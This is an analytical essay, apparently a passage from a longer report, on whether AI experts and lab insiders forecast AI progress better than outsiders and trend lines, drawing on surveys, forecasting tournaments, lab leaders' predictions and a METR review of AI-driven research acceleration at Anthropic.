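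But B does not prove that the insiders knew nothing. Suppose they had seen small training runs showing that the next generation of models would be better at almost everything. That would justify adding about 12 or 13 points to their answer to every question, while the differences between their answers might be noise. The regression's constant includes any shift common to all four questions, whether it came from information or sentiment. A test based on differences between questions will therefore miss private information about the whole field, which is the kind most relevant to HLMI.

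Comparing insiders' forecasts with the public forecast over several periods can help. If the insiders are 12 points higher before both a fast year and a slow year, they are probably just optimistic. If they are 12 points higher before the fast year but only 2 points higher before the slow one, they seem to have known which was coming. This test requires slow years as well as fast ones, and AI has had few slow years recently.

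### Rises in confidence that last

*Information, Animal Spirits, and the Meaning of Innovations in Consumer Confidence* (Barsky and Sims, 2012) separates information from mood by tracking the economy after unexpected rises in confidence, especially in households' answers about business conditions over the next five years. If cheerful households simply spend more for a while, output should rise and then fall back as the mood passes. If households have correctly sensed that the economy will become more productive, output should rise gradually and stay higher.

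Barsky and Sims found the gradual, lasting pattern, then built a model of the economy in which confidence could change because of news about future productivity, "animal spirits" (moods that affect spending) or pure noise. All three contributed to changes in confidence, but news accounted for almost all of the link between confidence and later activity. A survey can therefore contain a lot of mood and still be useful, because the mood has little effect on what the survey predicts.

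Strong growth doesn't always follow a rise in consumer confidence. Fuhrer notes that American confidence rebounded strongly in the first half of 1991, but the economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.9 percent in the second half. Barsky and Sims used data from before 2020, when the link between the Michigan index and spending was much stronger than it is now.

The equivalent test for AI would be whether measured capability moves above its earlier trend and stays there after an unexpected rise in experts' optimism. But lasting progress would not necessarily mean that the optimists knew something. Optimism attracts investment in data centres, which still train models after the mood has passed. Sentiment could therefore produce the pattern that Barsky and Sims attribute to information.

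### Expectations that follow the past

Investors' expectations can agree with one another without being informed. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) collected six measures of what investors expected from the stock market between 1963 and 2011. The measures agreed closely, but investors were responding to the recent past. They expected high returns after prices had risen, yet high expectations tended to come before poor returns. Their expectations also moved in the opposite direction to the returns that standard valuation models predicted.

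To tell information from sentiment, a researcher checks whether expectations rise after a good period, and then whether high expectations come before good or bad outcomes. The second check is more important, because following the past is often sensible. If test scores have risen by about 10 points a year for five years, a forecast of another 10 is reasonable. But if experts raise their forecast to 20 after one exceptional year and scores rise by 12 the next year, they have read too much into the exceptional year.

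AI experts may have less reason than investors to distrust a recent run of success. A share that has become expensive tends to return less afterwards, partly because of its price. A high test score doesn't make further improvement harder in the same direct way, unless it is near the top of the scale. Greenwood and Shleifer's result is therefore a reason to be wary of agreement among respondents, but it doesn't imply that AI progress will disappoint after every burst of enthusiasm.

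The AI Impacts surveys contain a little evidence on what respondents think about the recent past. Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether their own area had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. The share who chose the second half was 67 percent in 2016, 56 percent in 2022 and 60 percent in 2023. The share fell between 2016 and 2022 while the forecast date for HLMI moved slightly earlier, so respondents were not simply turning a sense of acceleration into an earlier date. Three surveys can't establish much more than that, and the question covers whole careers rather than the previous year.

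### Forecast errors and revisions

The tests so far need either a public forecast or a record of the past. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) introduced a test that needs only a group's successive forecasts of an event and the event's outcome. It checks whether people who have just raised their forecast should have raised it further.

Suppose news justifies raising forecasts of next year's inflation by one percentage point, but 54 percent of forecasters miss it. The average forecast rises by only 0.46 points, and if nothing else happens, inflation exceeds that average by 0.54 points. The error is about 1.2 times the revision (0.54 / 0.46). In general, if a share λ of forecasters miss the news, a regression of errors on revisions has a slope of λ / (1 − λ).

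Coibion and Gorodnichenko's main estimate, for American professional forecasters' predictions of inflation, was a slope of about 1.2. That slope could mean that the average forecaster updates only every six or seven months, or that everybody sees the news but gives it too little weight because it is unreliable. Their earlier paper, *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008), measured the delay by following forecasts after economic shocks, and found that the average error took roughly six months to a year to halve.

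A slope of zero would mean that the average forecast fully reflected the news. A negative slope would mean that people had overreacted, so that outcomes fell short after forecasts rose, as they should if mood drives the survey. A positive slope is more encouraging, because it means the group moved in the right direction but too little, and a user can improve on its average by moving a little further. But it does not show that anyone had private information, since people who react slowly to public news would produce the same slope.

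*Intrinsic expectations persistence* (Fuhrer, 2019) qualifies this account. Fuhrer looked at individual forecasters instead of the average and found that they tend to stay close to their own previous forecasts even when they have new information. This was true in all the surveys he studied, which covered inflation, unemployment, interest rates and growth. He decisively rejects the two standard explanations, infrequent updating and noisy information, at the individual level. An AI panel might therefore move slowly even if every member had read every new paper, because members are reluctant to depart from their previous forecasts.

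### How the survey dates have moved

The AI Impacts dates for a 50% chance of HLMI look like a case of slow updating. Portfolio gives them as 2061, 2059, 2047 and 2042. Grace and colleagues give 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 round, but they also describe that forecast as 37 years away, which would be 2059, so the difference is probably due to rounding. Using 2060 would change the size of two moves by a year, but every move would still be toward an earlier date.

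| Interval between rounds | Time between rounds | HLMI date | FAOL date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | About 6 years | 1 or 2 years earlier | 28 years later |
| 2022 to 2023 | About 15 months | 12 or 13 years earlier | 48 years earlier |
| 2023 to 2024 | About 14 months | 5 years earlier | 18 years earlier |

The HLMI date moved earlier every time. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because the forecast would already include anything that made it predictable. A run of moves in one direction therefore suggests that respondents adjusted too little at each step. The move between 2022 and 2023 was also too large to be sampling noise. In the format that asks for years, Grace and colleagues found that a difference that large would appear in about one in 10,000 surveys if opinion had not changed.

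The full test compares revisions with errors, which nobody can calculate until high-level machine intelligence arrives. The run of revisions alone is weak evidence. If each move were equally likely to be earlier or later, three moves would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The date for full automation of labor moved later before it moved earlier. Most dates for individual tasks also moved later between 2016 and 2022, but in 2023, 21 of 32 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier.

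The rule about unpredictable revisions strictly applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as HLMI by 2050, and not to a median date. If someone gives HLMI the same chance of arriving every year and expects even odds within 20 years, then after a year without HLMI the median is still 20 years away, so the median date has moved a year later. After eight such years, it would be eight years later. In the surveys, the median date moved 19 years earlier over the same length of time, so the wait fell from 45 years to 18. The 19-year shift may therefore understate the change in opinion.

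A more serious difficulty is that AI Impacts surveyed different people each time. Suppose that between two rounds, newcomers replace a fifth of the pool and expect HLMI 25 years sooner than the people who left. The average date would move five years earlier, as much as the last move in the table, without anyone changing their mind. People who entered AI after ChatGPT might well differ from their predecessors in this way. The intervals between rounds also vary in length and in the amount of AI news. For both reasons, these four surveys can't show that anyone updated slowly.

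LEAP's repeated question about AI's effect on society by 2040 avoids that problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked it in summer 2025 and again nine months later, using a scale of technologies that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

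These averages don't show how much individual answers moved in both directions. Fifteen percent of participants went up by more than one level, 11 percent went down by more than one, and the other 74 percent stayed within one level of their first answer. If a shared mood had driven the revisions, participants should have moved together more than this. But we can't tell from one revision whether the next will go the same way, so these answers are weak evidence about slow updating.

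The gap between the groups is more informative. Superforecasters began 0.36 levels below the experts and finished 0.17 below, because they moved about twice as far. The information view predicts this narrowing if experts noticed something in 2025 that became obvious to others by 2026. However, superforecasters may just respond faster to public news, and both groups may still be wrong about 2040. The revision test requires questions that resolve within a year or two, with the same people answering at least twice before each one resolves. If people revised their forecasts upward on many questions and the outcomes exceeded even the revised forecasts, that would be good evidence of slow updating.

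### Too few questions and too many shared surprises

A researcher needs many resolved questions to tell information from sentiment. The insider from earlier had a slope of 0.36 because private information moved the answers by 6 points and everything else moved them by 8. If the unforeseeable part of each outcome is typically 20 points, the researcher needs about 250 independent questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting that slope at the usual 5 percent significance level. Yes-or-no questions require a larger sample because the outcome can only be 0 or 100. With a public forecast of 50 percent, the unforeseeable part is close to 50 points, and the researcher needs about 1,500 questions.

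Surveying more experts doesn't add outcomes to check their forecasts against. Short-term questions resolve sooner, but accuracy on them is weak evidence of skill at predicting when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive.

AI questions are not independent either, because one discovery can affect many of them at once. Consumer surveys have the same problem. *Consumer Sentiment* (2001) examined the individual household answers behind the Michigan index and found that people's errors did not average out even over almost 20 years. Among other errors, households underestimated how far inflation would fall in the early 1980s. A large event like that makes thousands of answers wrong in the same direction, so a researcher can easily mistake one surprise for a permanent bias.

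A surprise that affects every question equally raises the average but doesn't change the slope, as in case B. A surprise that affects a whole category is a bigger problem. Suppose 125 questions concern programming and 125 concern robots, and insiders are optimistic about programming because most of them are programmers. If one new training method then improves every programming score, their forecasts will show a strongly positive slope across 250 questions, even though they were right about only one thing. Treating each category as a single observation is safer, but it leaves the researcher with only two observations.

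### Insiders who cause what they forecast

A laboratory employee may forecast an event correctly because the laboratory makes it happen. Forecasts based on the laboratory's plans will have a slope near 1 in an encompassing test, because outsiders didn't know those plans. The success of such forecasts is not evidence of insight into how fast AI can advance.

The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts raised the same problem, because the Fed also sets the interest rates that affect inflation. Romer and Romer found that the Fed tended to raise rates after its staff had predicted more inflation than commercial forecasters had. If the staff had predicted high inflation because they knew that the Fed was about to cut rates, cuts should have followed instead. The staff had apparently seen inflation coming, and the Fed then tried to reduce it.

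A forecast can make itself false as well as true, as when an insider's warning persuades the company to delay a model. If the company disclosed enough to show whether the model had the predicted ability, a tester could score that separately from whether the company released the model.

Asking insiders about other companies also helps. An Anthropic employee can influence when Anthropic releases its next model but has little control over Google DeepMind's test scores. If the employee beats the public forecast only on Anthropic's launches, the advantage probably comes from knowing or carrying out the company's plans. If the advantage extends to rivals' results, the employee has learned something about the field or is unusually good at interpreting public information.

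## Whether experts have forecast AI better than outsiders and trend lines

No study of AI forecasts has yet come close to the 250 independent questions that a good test for private information might need. But researchers have scored several smaller sets of forecasts, which show who was most accurate and whether people guessed too high or too low.

The oldest of them began in 2021, when the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had people predict the best scores AI models would reach on public tests, including MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress between 2021 and 2023, and the true scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", meaning they had thought scores that high were very unlikely.

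### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) made their forecasts between June and October 2022, the last of them a month before ChatGPT came out. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three are scores on the tests MATH, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

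| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The experts forecast all four outcomes better than the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give the experts' forecasts about 65 times as much support as the superforecasters'. But all four resulted from the same improvement in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3, which is modest evidence that the experts understood AI better.

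The experts' forecasts were still poor. On the Olympiad question, their Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

Across all 38 questions in a Forecasting Research Institute comparison, experts answering questions in their own fields were no more accurate than superforecasters. The most and least accurate of these groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both experts and superforecasters were much more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

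Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule can't have worked for MATH, where scores rose far above what people expected. The result for all 38 questions is therefore a good reason to take trend lines seriously in general, but it is weak evidence on whether they beat experts on AI.

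Accuracy on these questions also did not show whose long-range views to trust, since participants who did well were as worried about catastrophes by 2100 as those who did badly. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

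The tournament also asked about climate technology, where the experts' greater optimism made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

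Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and these climate technologies. AI then advanced faster than either group had predicted, while the climate technologies advanced more slowly. A general tendency to expect rapid progress in one's own field would produce this pattern. If the experts had differed only because they knew more, they should also have been closer to the truth about hydrogen.

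The contrast would be more convincing if the same people had answered both sets of questions. The tournament's 80 experts included 32 in AI and 9 in climate. The comparison matched experts with their own fields, so the climate forecasts presumably came from nine people at most. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that 51 percent of experts and 19 percent of superforecasters dropped out. If every field lost experts at that rate, about 16 AI specialists and four or five climate specialists stayed to the end.

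A defender of the information view could also argue that the two kinds of expert face different tasks. The price of hydrogen depends on electricity costs, subsidies and other people's decisions about building factories, whereas AI researchers forecast the results of their own work. AI experts might have had real knowledge even if climate experts were only hopeful. Two climate questions can't rule this out, especially since the Institute singled them out as surprises. But this argument needs a different explanation for each group, while optimism about one's own field explains both.

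Even so, optimism can explain only the difference between experts and superforecasters, which was often smaller than the error they shared. On hydrogen, the superforecasters' forecast was $3 too low, and the experts' was $1 lower still. On the Olympiad, the two groups' forecasts were 6 points apart, and both were more than 90 points from the outcome.

### A survey about 2025

One-year forecasts made around the end of 2024 were much more accurate. AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

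Most respondents fell between experts and the public. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. About 73 percent reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15 percent had more than five years of it. They also expected much faster progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did, with half expecting HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
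|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
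| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The last column shows how well respondents judged their own uncertainty. They could add a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. For the five AI tests, an average of 81 percent of these ranges contained it. Only a minority of respondents gave a range, and the OSWorld share may have been calculated before Epoch corrected that outcome from 66.3 to 72.6 percent. Even so, these respondents were far better calibrated than one would expect from the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts.

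Some respondents underestimated the top Cybench score because they thought companies would hesitate to publish a high one, which would look like evidence of a dangerous hacking ability. The companies published high scores anyway. Laboratories do have motives to understate progress, but adjusting for a motive without knowing how strong it is can make a forecast less accurate. Epoch also noticed that some respondents who underestimated the score had not extrapolated earlier trends at all.

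A trend line would have underestimated revenue. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, more than a third below the $30.4 billion the companies reached.

Respondents did worse when the outcome depended on a company's judgement about its own models. Their median forecasts were a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for biological, chemical and nuclear risks. The survey counted all three ratings as having risen. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50 percent each time.

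The survey also shows how knowing an unpublished result can help a forecaster. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 percent to about 25 percent by the company's own measurement. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual outcome before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterwards, so if anything forecasters reacted too strongly to the news. An OpenAI employee who knew o3's score in early December could have improved on the early forecasts without any special talent for forecasting, but only until the score became public within weeks.

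Knowing a test well did not guarantee an accurate forecast either. Epoch created FrontierMath, and in May 2025 the Epoch researcher who wrote the analysis expected the best score to clearly exceed 50 percent by the end of the year. He also thought a forecast of 75 percent would have been reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. He now attributes the error partly to reading too much into o3.

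People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. On a scoring scale where higher is better and individual results ran from about −6 to 2, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, a difference well within chance. AI improved so much that year that the more optimistic group might have been expected to be more accurate. Perhaps it wasn't because even the less optimistic half of the respondents expected a lot of progress, so their forecasts were already about high enough.

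### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

The questions put to the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel have had less time to resolve, but AI has already passed several of the panel's forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared them with events in October 2026. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025, so he was also scoring himself.

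| Question | Forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score on hard problems, 2026 | 14% (experts), 23% (Todd) | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public), 6 (Todd) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
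| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts underestimated it too, but by less. He thinks only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

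Two different scores have been reported for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its question between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and then reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33 percent on the problems from the third quarter of that year. Todd says that AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. According to a reader's comment under the Institute's report, there were only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Eight out of 15 is 53 percent, so a later model or another attempt may have solved just three more. The higher score could also come from a different quarter's problems. The Institute treats 33 percent as a minimum for the final answer, which is consistent with the higher score.

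Experts' forecasts were too low on either figure, but the small problem set exaggerates their error. A forecast of 14 percent is about two problems out of 15. The same reader pointed out that no earlier model had solved more than one of the hard problems, although the four best had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five. By that count, AI as a whole improved much less than the best single model's jump from one problem to five suggests.

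The Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey about METR's time horizon on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This new record already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and was within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. (Todd says AI reached 3 hours in April, probably because he dates the result by the model rather than by METR's publication.)

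On this question, the superforecasters expected slightly more progress than the experts. If the record ends the year above 3.45 hours, the midpoint between the two forecasts, the superforecasters will have been more accurate. The difference between the forecasts is trivial, but that result would be an exception to Todd's ranking.

People who expected almost everything else in AI to move fast still underestimated revenue. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. He says the only one of his own forecasts that may prove too high is revenue of $225 billion for all the frontier companies by the end of 2026.

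Todd's comparison is biased towards finding that people underestimated AI progress. If AI passes a December forecast in May, the forecast is already known to be too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until December. Scoring a panel before its deadlines therefore reveals the underestimates first. The work-use figure, the 2025 survey and the tournament avoid this problem because their deadlines have passed. The survey and the tournament also include overestimates, such as the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

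Todd and most of the other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. They underestimated how fast AI's test scores and revenue would rise, but that does not mean they underestimated everything AI might change.

### Which trend line

Someone who extended a published trend could have beaten most of these forecasts, but only by choosing the right trend. AI progress sped up in 2024. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay at the new rate or return to the old one, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between. Progress stayed at the new rate, so the faster trend was more accurate.

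Forecasts of METR's time horizon depend heavily on which trend is extrapolated. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 implies a doubling every seven months. From the same starting point, a doubling every four months gives about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. The experts may have been extrapolating an older, slower trend rather than resisting the trend.

Todd also admits to an error that makes a trend look flatter than it is, which is expecting a score to keep rising by the same number of points. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that doubles from 2 to 4 percent in one period should double again in the next, rather than gain another 2 points. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both this habit and his lean towards the old trend, and he says his forecasts improved. Neither correction required unpublished information.

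Choosing a trend line can take judgement, which complicates any claim that trend lines beat experts. In the XPT, the Institute applied one mechanical rule to many questions, and the rule did at least as well as the participants. But in Todd's case, the faster trend looks obviously right in October 2026, while choosing it in early 2025 took judgement. A fair contest between experts and a trend line would fix the data, the starting date and the type of curve before anybody knew the outcome.

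### The mathematics problem

The largest known error concerns mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Mathematicians have not yet formally validated that solution, and Todd warns that validation could take several years. If the solution is correct, the median researcher's forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. If it contains a fatal error, 2054 could still look reasonable for a Millennium problem, although the hundreds of lesser results that OpenAI published in October, some of which are also unverified, would make that date hard to defend.

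This forecast can't show whether experts beat outsiders, because AI Impacts asked only researchers. Todd, who was more optimistic than most panellists, had put the chance of an AI solution by December 2027 at 7 percent. He had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that require a new idea. Many researchers may have assumed the same, and it would have seemed sensible to anyone looking at published test scores in 2024.

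The error shows only that the typical published researcher had no useful advance warning. Any lab staff who knew better would have been too few to shift the median.

### Where the experts' lead could have come from

The 2022 tournament remains the clearest case of experts beating generalists on AI, and the experts could have done it without unpublished information. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY were public tests with public scores. AI specialists were more likely to have read the papers that showed larger models doing better, whereas many superforecasters had to learn the subject during the tournament. That would be the same kind of advantage that Romer and Romer attributed to the Federal Reserve's staff, who seemed better at interpreting public information.

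Another explanation is selection. According to the full study, as quoted in the same discussion of the tournament's announcement, 42 percent of experts across all fields but only 9 percent of superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about powerful AI is common. One commenter suggested that specialists who would commit months to such a project, and then not drop out, were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Such people may have expected rapid AI progress before they saw the questions, and that expectation proved right in the years after 2022.

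The tournament paid participants who wrote persuasive explanations, so experts had good reason to share what they knew. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute found that few people changed their minds. The experts probably offered arguments based on public evidence, and the superforecasters read and discounted them. A less likely explanation is that the experts had reasons they couldn't disclose. One participant recalled hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for feedback, so some good arguments may have gone unread.

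The experts' lead has also become harder to find. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, and that where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. By May 2026 the superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts did. The institute reported that they also expected AGI slightly sooner, with a median year of 2047 compared with the experts' 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The two groups gave almost the same forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026. Those forecasts should have differed if unpublished results had been giving the experts a steady advantage, because such results bear directly on the next eight months. But LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, who are no more likely than superforecasters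 to have seen an unreleased model.

Both groups' forecasts were too slow, but that does not rule out private information. A researcher who had seen a promising unpublished result in 2022 might have raised the chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 from 2 percent to 9. The result would have been useful information, yet the forecast would still have looked badly wrong in July 2025. An enthusiast without that information, or a specialist who had read the public papers carefully, could also have given 9 percent.

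## Whether frontier-lab staff know more than other experts

Published accuracy scores for AI forecasts mostly come from groups that mix a few lab employees with many people who have never seen an unreleased model. If the lab employees do know more, averaging their scores with those of economists and policy researchers will hide it.

### Company staff on the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel began with 76 people from the AI industry, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 people from policy organisations and think tanks. The Institute reported no systematic differences between the four groups' forecasts. That seems to count against the information view, under which we would expect the industry group's forecasts to differ from the others. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly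 a chip maker.

Suppose all 20 insiders had seen something that made them raise a probability by 10 points. The average for the industry group would rise by 10 × 20 / 76, or 2.6 points. If individual answers typically vary by 25 points, chance produces a gap of about 4 points between two groups of 76 people. So the insiders could have had valuable information and the Institute would still have found no difference.

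Scoring the subgroups on resolved questions would be more informative than comparing their averages, but the Institute and Todd have published scores only for the experts as one group. Even separate scores for the 20 wouldn't settle much, because few questions have resolved so far and many of those depend on the same model releases.

In their 25 interviews, Field and colleagues did find that laboratory researchers took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Those interviews were about automating AI research, the part of the field that laboratory staff see most closely, whereas LEAP's questions cover a much wider range of topics.

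### What laboratory leaders predicted

Lab leaders see more than almost any panellist and make some dated predictions under their own names, but they also gain the most from sounding confident. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

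Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, the forecast almost certainly failed. In October 2025 he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Yet in *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026. If the share had passed 90 percent, Anthropic would probably have said so. Both statements could be true if Amodei was counting drafts that engineers later threw away, or only certain teams. But measured by merged code, the forecast had probably still not come true at Anthropic fourteen months after he made it.

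Amodei was nevertheless right about the scale of the change. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of a gradual rise to 20 percent would have been much further off. But he had unusual influence over the result, since Anthropic decides which tools its engineers use.

Anthropic made a broader forecast in the same month, in a submission to the White House. It expected powerful AI systems to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. This window has not closed, but Anthropic's recent statements suggest that its systems haven't reached that level. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to use judgement in choosing goals. On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor,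 though "it may be capable of it in the near future", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A system with these limits could still match Nobel laureates at answering hard questions, so the disagreement over whether the forecast came true will probably be about what counts as matching them.

OpenAI stated its prediction as a goal. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that it had met the first goal. But Altman had not specified in his announcement which tasks an intern must do, how often it must succeed or who would decide, so OpenAI could still adjust the standard when it judged its own success.

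Critics of OpenAI's claim can point to data from inside the company. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse on real research work at OpenAI and Google than on public tests. He measures the length of the longest tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's AI can complete with at least 80 percent success. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would have predicted. This suggests that "intern" should not be taken to mean a person who can be left alone for a month. OpenAI's claim could still be true, because an intern can be useful without handling long projects.

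Todd estimates that what laboratory leaders said would take six months has usually taken six to eighteen. Amodei's forecast about code fits that range if the share passed 90 percent during the summer of 2026. A forecaster could therefore treat a leader's "six months" as roughly a year. However, Todd's range is a personal judgement about a loose collection of public statements, and nobody has compiled and scored a complete list of leaders' forecasts. People are more likely to remember bold forecasts that failed or succeeded spectacularly.

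Even a complete list of forecasts would not show whether lab staff know more or are just more optimistic, because when progress is fast, early forecasts prove more accurate whatever the reason for them. A better test is to show a company's unpublished results to outsiders who didn't expect them and see whether they change their minds.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to such a test. Anthropic invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff studied the company's internal records, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed employees in about 15 sessions.

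METR wasn't an obvious choice for a company that wanted a flattering review. METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument overlooked ways AI could substantially speed up research. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. But the companies it works with give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

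The Indian Express reports that METR described its pipeline of information as "relatively narrow" and said Anthropic had refused a small number of requests. Markus Brinsa writes in a company blog post, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. It knew their scores only from Anthropic's records.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This was a judgement, and the team was not unanimous. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

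METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that factors such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successor.) The public can't check the 80 percent estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

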